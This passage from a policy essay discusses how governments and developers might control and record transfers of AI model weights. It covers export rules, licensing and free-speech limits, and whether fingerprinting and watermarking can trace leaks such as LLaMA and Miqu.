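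Commerce could reply that users can distil the model from its answers. But the rules already exclude object code, the form of a program that computers run, from this kind of export, even though skilled engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The essay argues that there is no clear reason to treat the possibility of distillation differently. It accepts that handing over the weights themselves would probably be a release of technology. On that reading, the law is better suited to a record of weight transfers than to the order Commerce issued.

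The order still worked as a control because Anthropic ran the service and could switch it off, which nobody could do with Kimi K3.1 Pro. With records of each user's nationality, Anthropic could have kept the models available to Americans instead of shutting them down worldwide, though users would have lost some privacy.

A government review system for new models has since developed, but its terms are secret. In October, Conner (2026) described it in *The Many Open Questions* as de facto licensing and noted that even which models it covered was unclear. Tech Brew reported that it covers only closed models, citing people with knowledge of the framework. One likely reason is that users can strip the safeguards from open weights after any review.

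A law requiring licences to transfer or publish weights could also face a constitutional challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system either way. A duty to record private transfers to cloud hosts would probably be easier to defend, because it would restrict much less than requiring permission before publishing.

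### Whether records help after a leak

Even if a manifest can't prevent or reveal copying, it might show who was responsible. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* makes the related point that when a modified model produces harmful content, it is difficult to assign responsibility without knowing which model it was derived from.

To hold the right company responsible after a theft, somebody has to notice the stolen model, prove where it came from and trace the leak to one custodian. If the chances of success at these steps were 50, 90 and 50 percent, the chance of completing all three would be 22.5 percent. These figures are invented, but they show why an excellent fingerprint adds little if most thefts go unnoticed.

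The last step is harder than it is for waste because a company can send a file and still keep a copy, whereas only one company has a drum at a time. If a developer sends its weights to three cloud hosts, four companies have identical files, and any of them could be the source of a leak years later. Marking each host's copy differently would narrow the search. Congress could also make all the companies that held the weights jointly liable, as Superfund does with waste generators, except any that could show the leak came from elsewhere. That would give each company a reason to check the others' security, but it would also punish careful companies for someone else's mistake.

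In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan, and Meta doesn't appear to have publicly identified the source. By contrast, the French developer Mistral knew within days which company was responsible for the leak of a model that appeared online as Miqu in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed and watermarked version of an older Mistral model. He didn't say whether the watermark had helped to identify the customer.

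Both leaks were easy to notice because they were public, but neither company could get its file back. A developer that knows the source of a leak can still withhold its next model from a careless customer, and the prospect of exposure gives customers a reason to be careful.

Records are much less useful against a foreign intelligence service, which could run stolen weights in its own data centre and never publish anything, so investigators would have no suspicious model to fingerprint. Their best evidence would be an unexplained read of the file or an unusual amount of outbound data, and they would have to find it in the logs without knowing that anything had been stolen.
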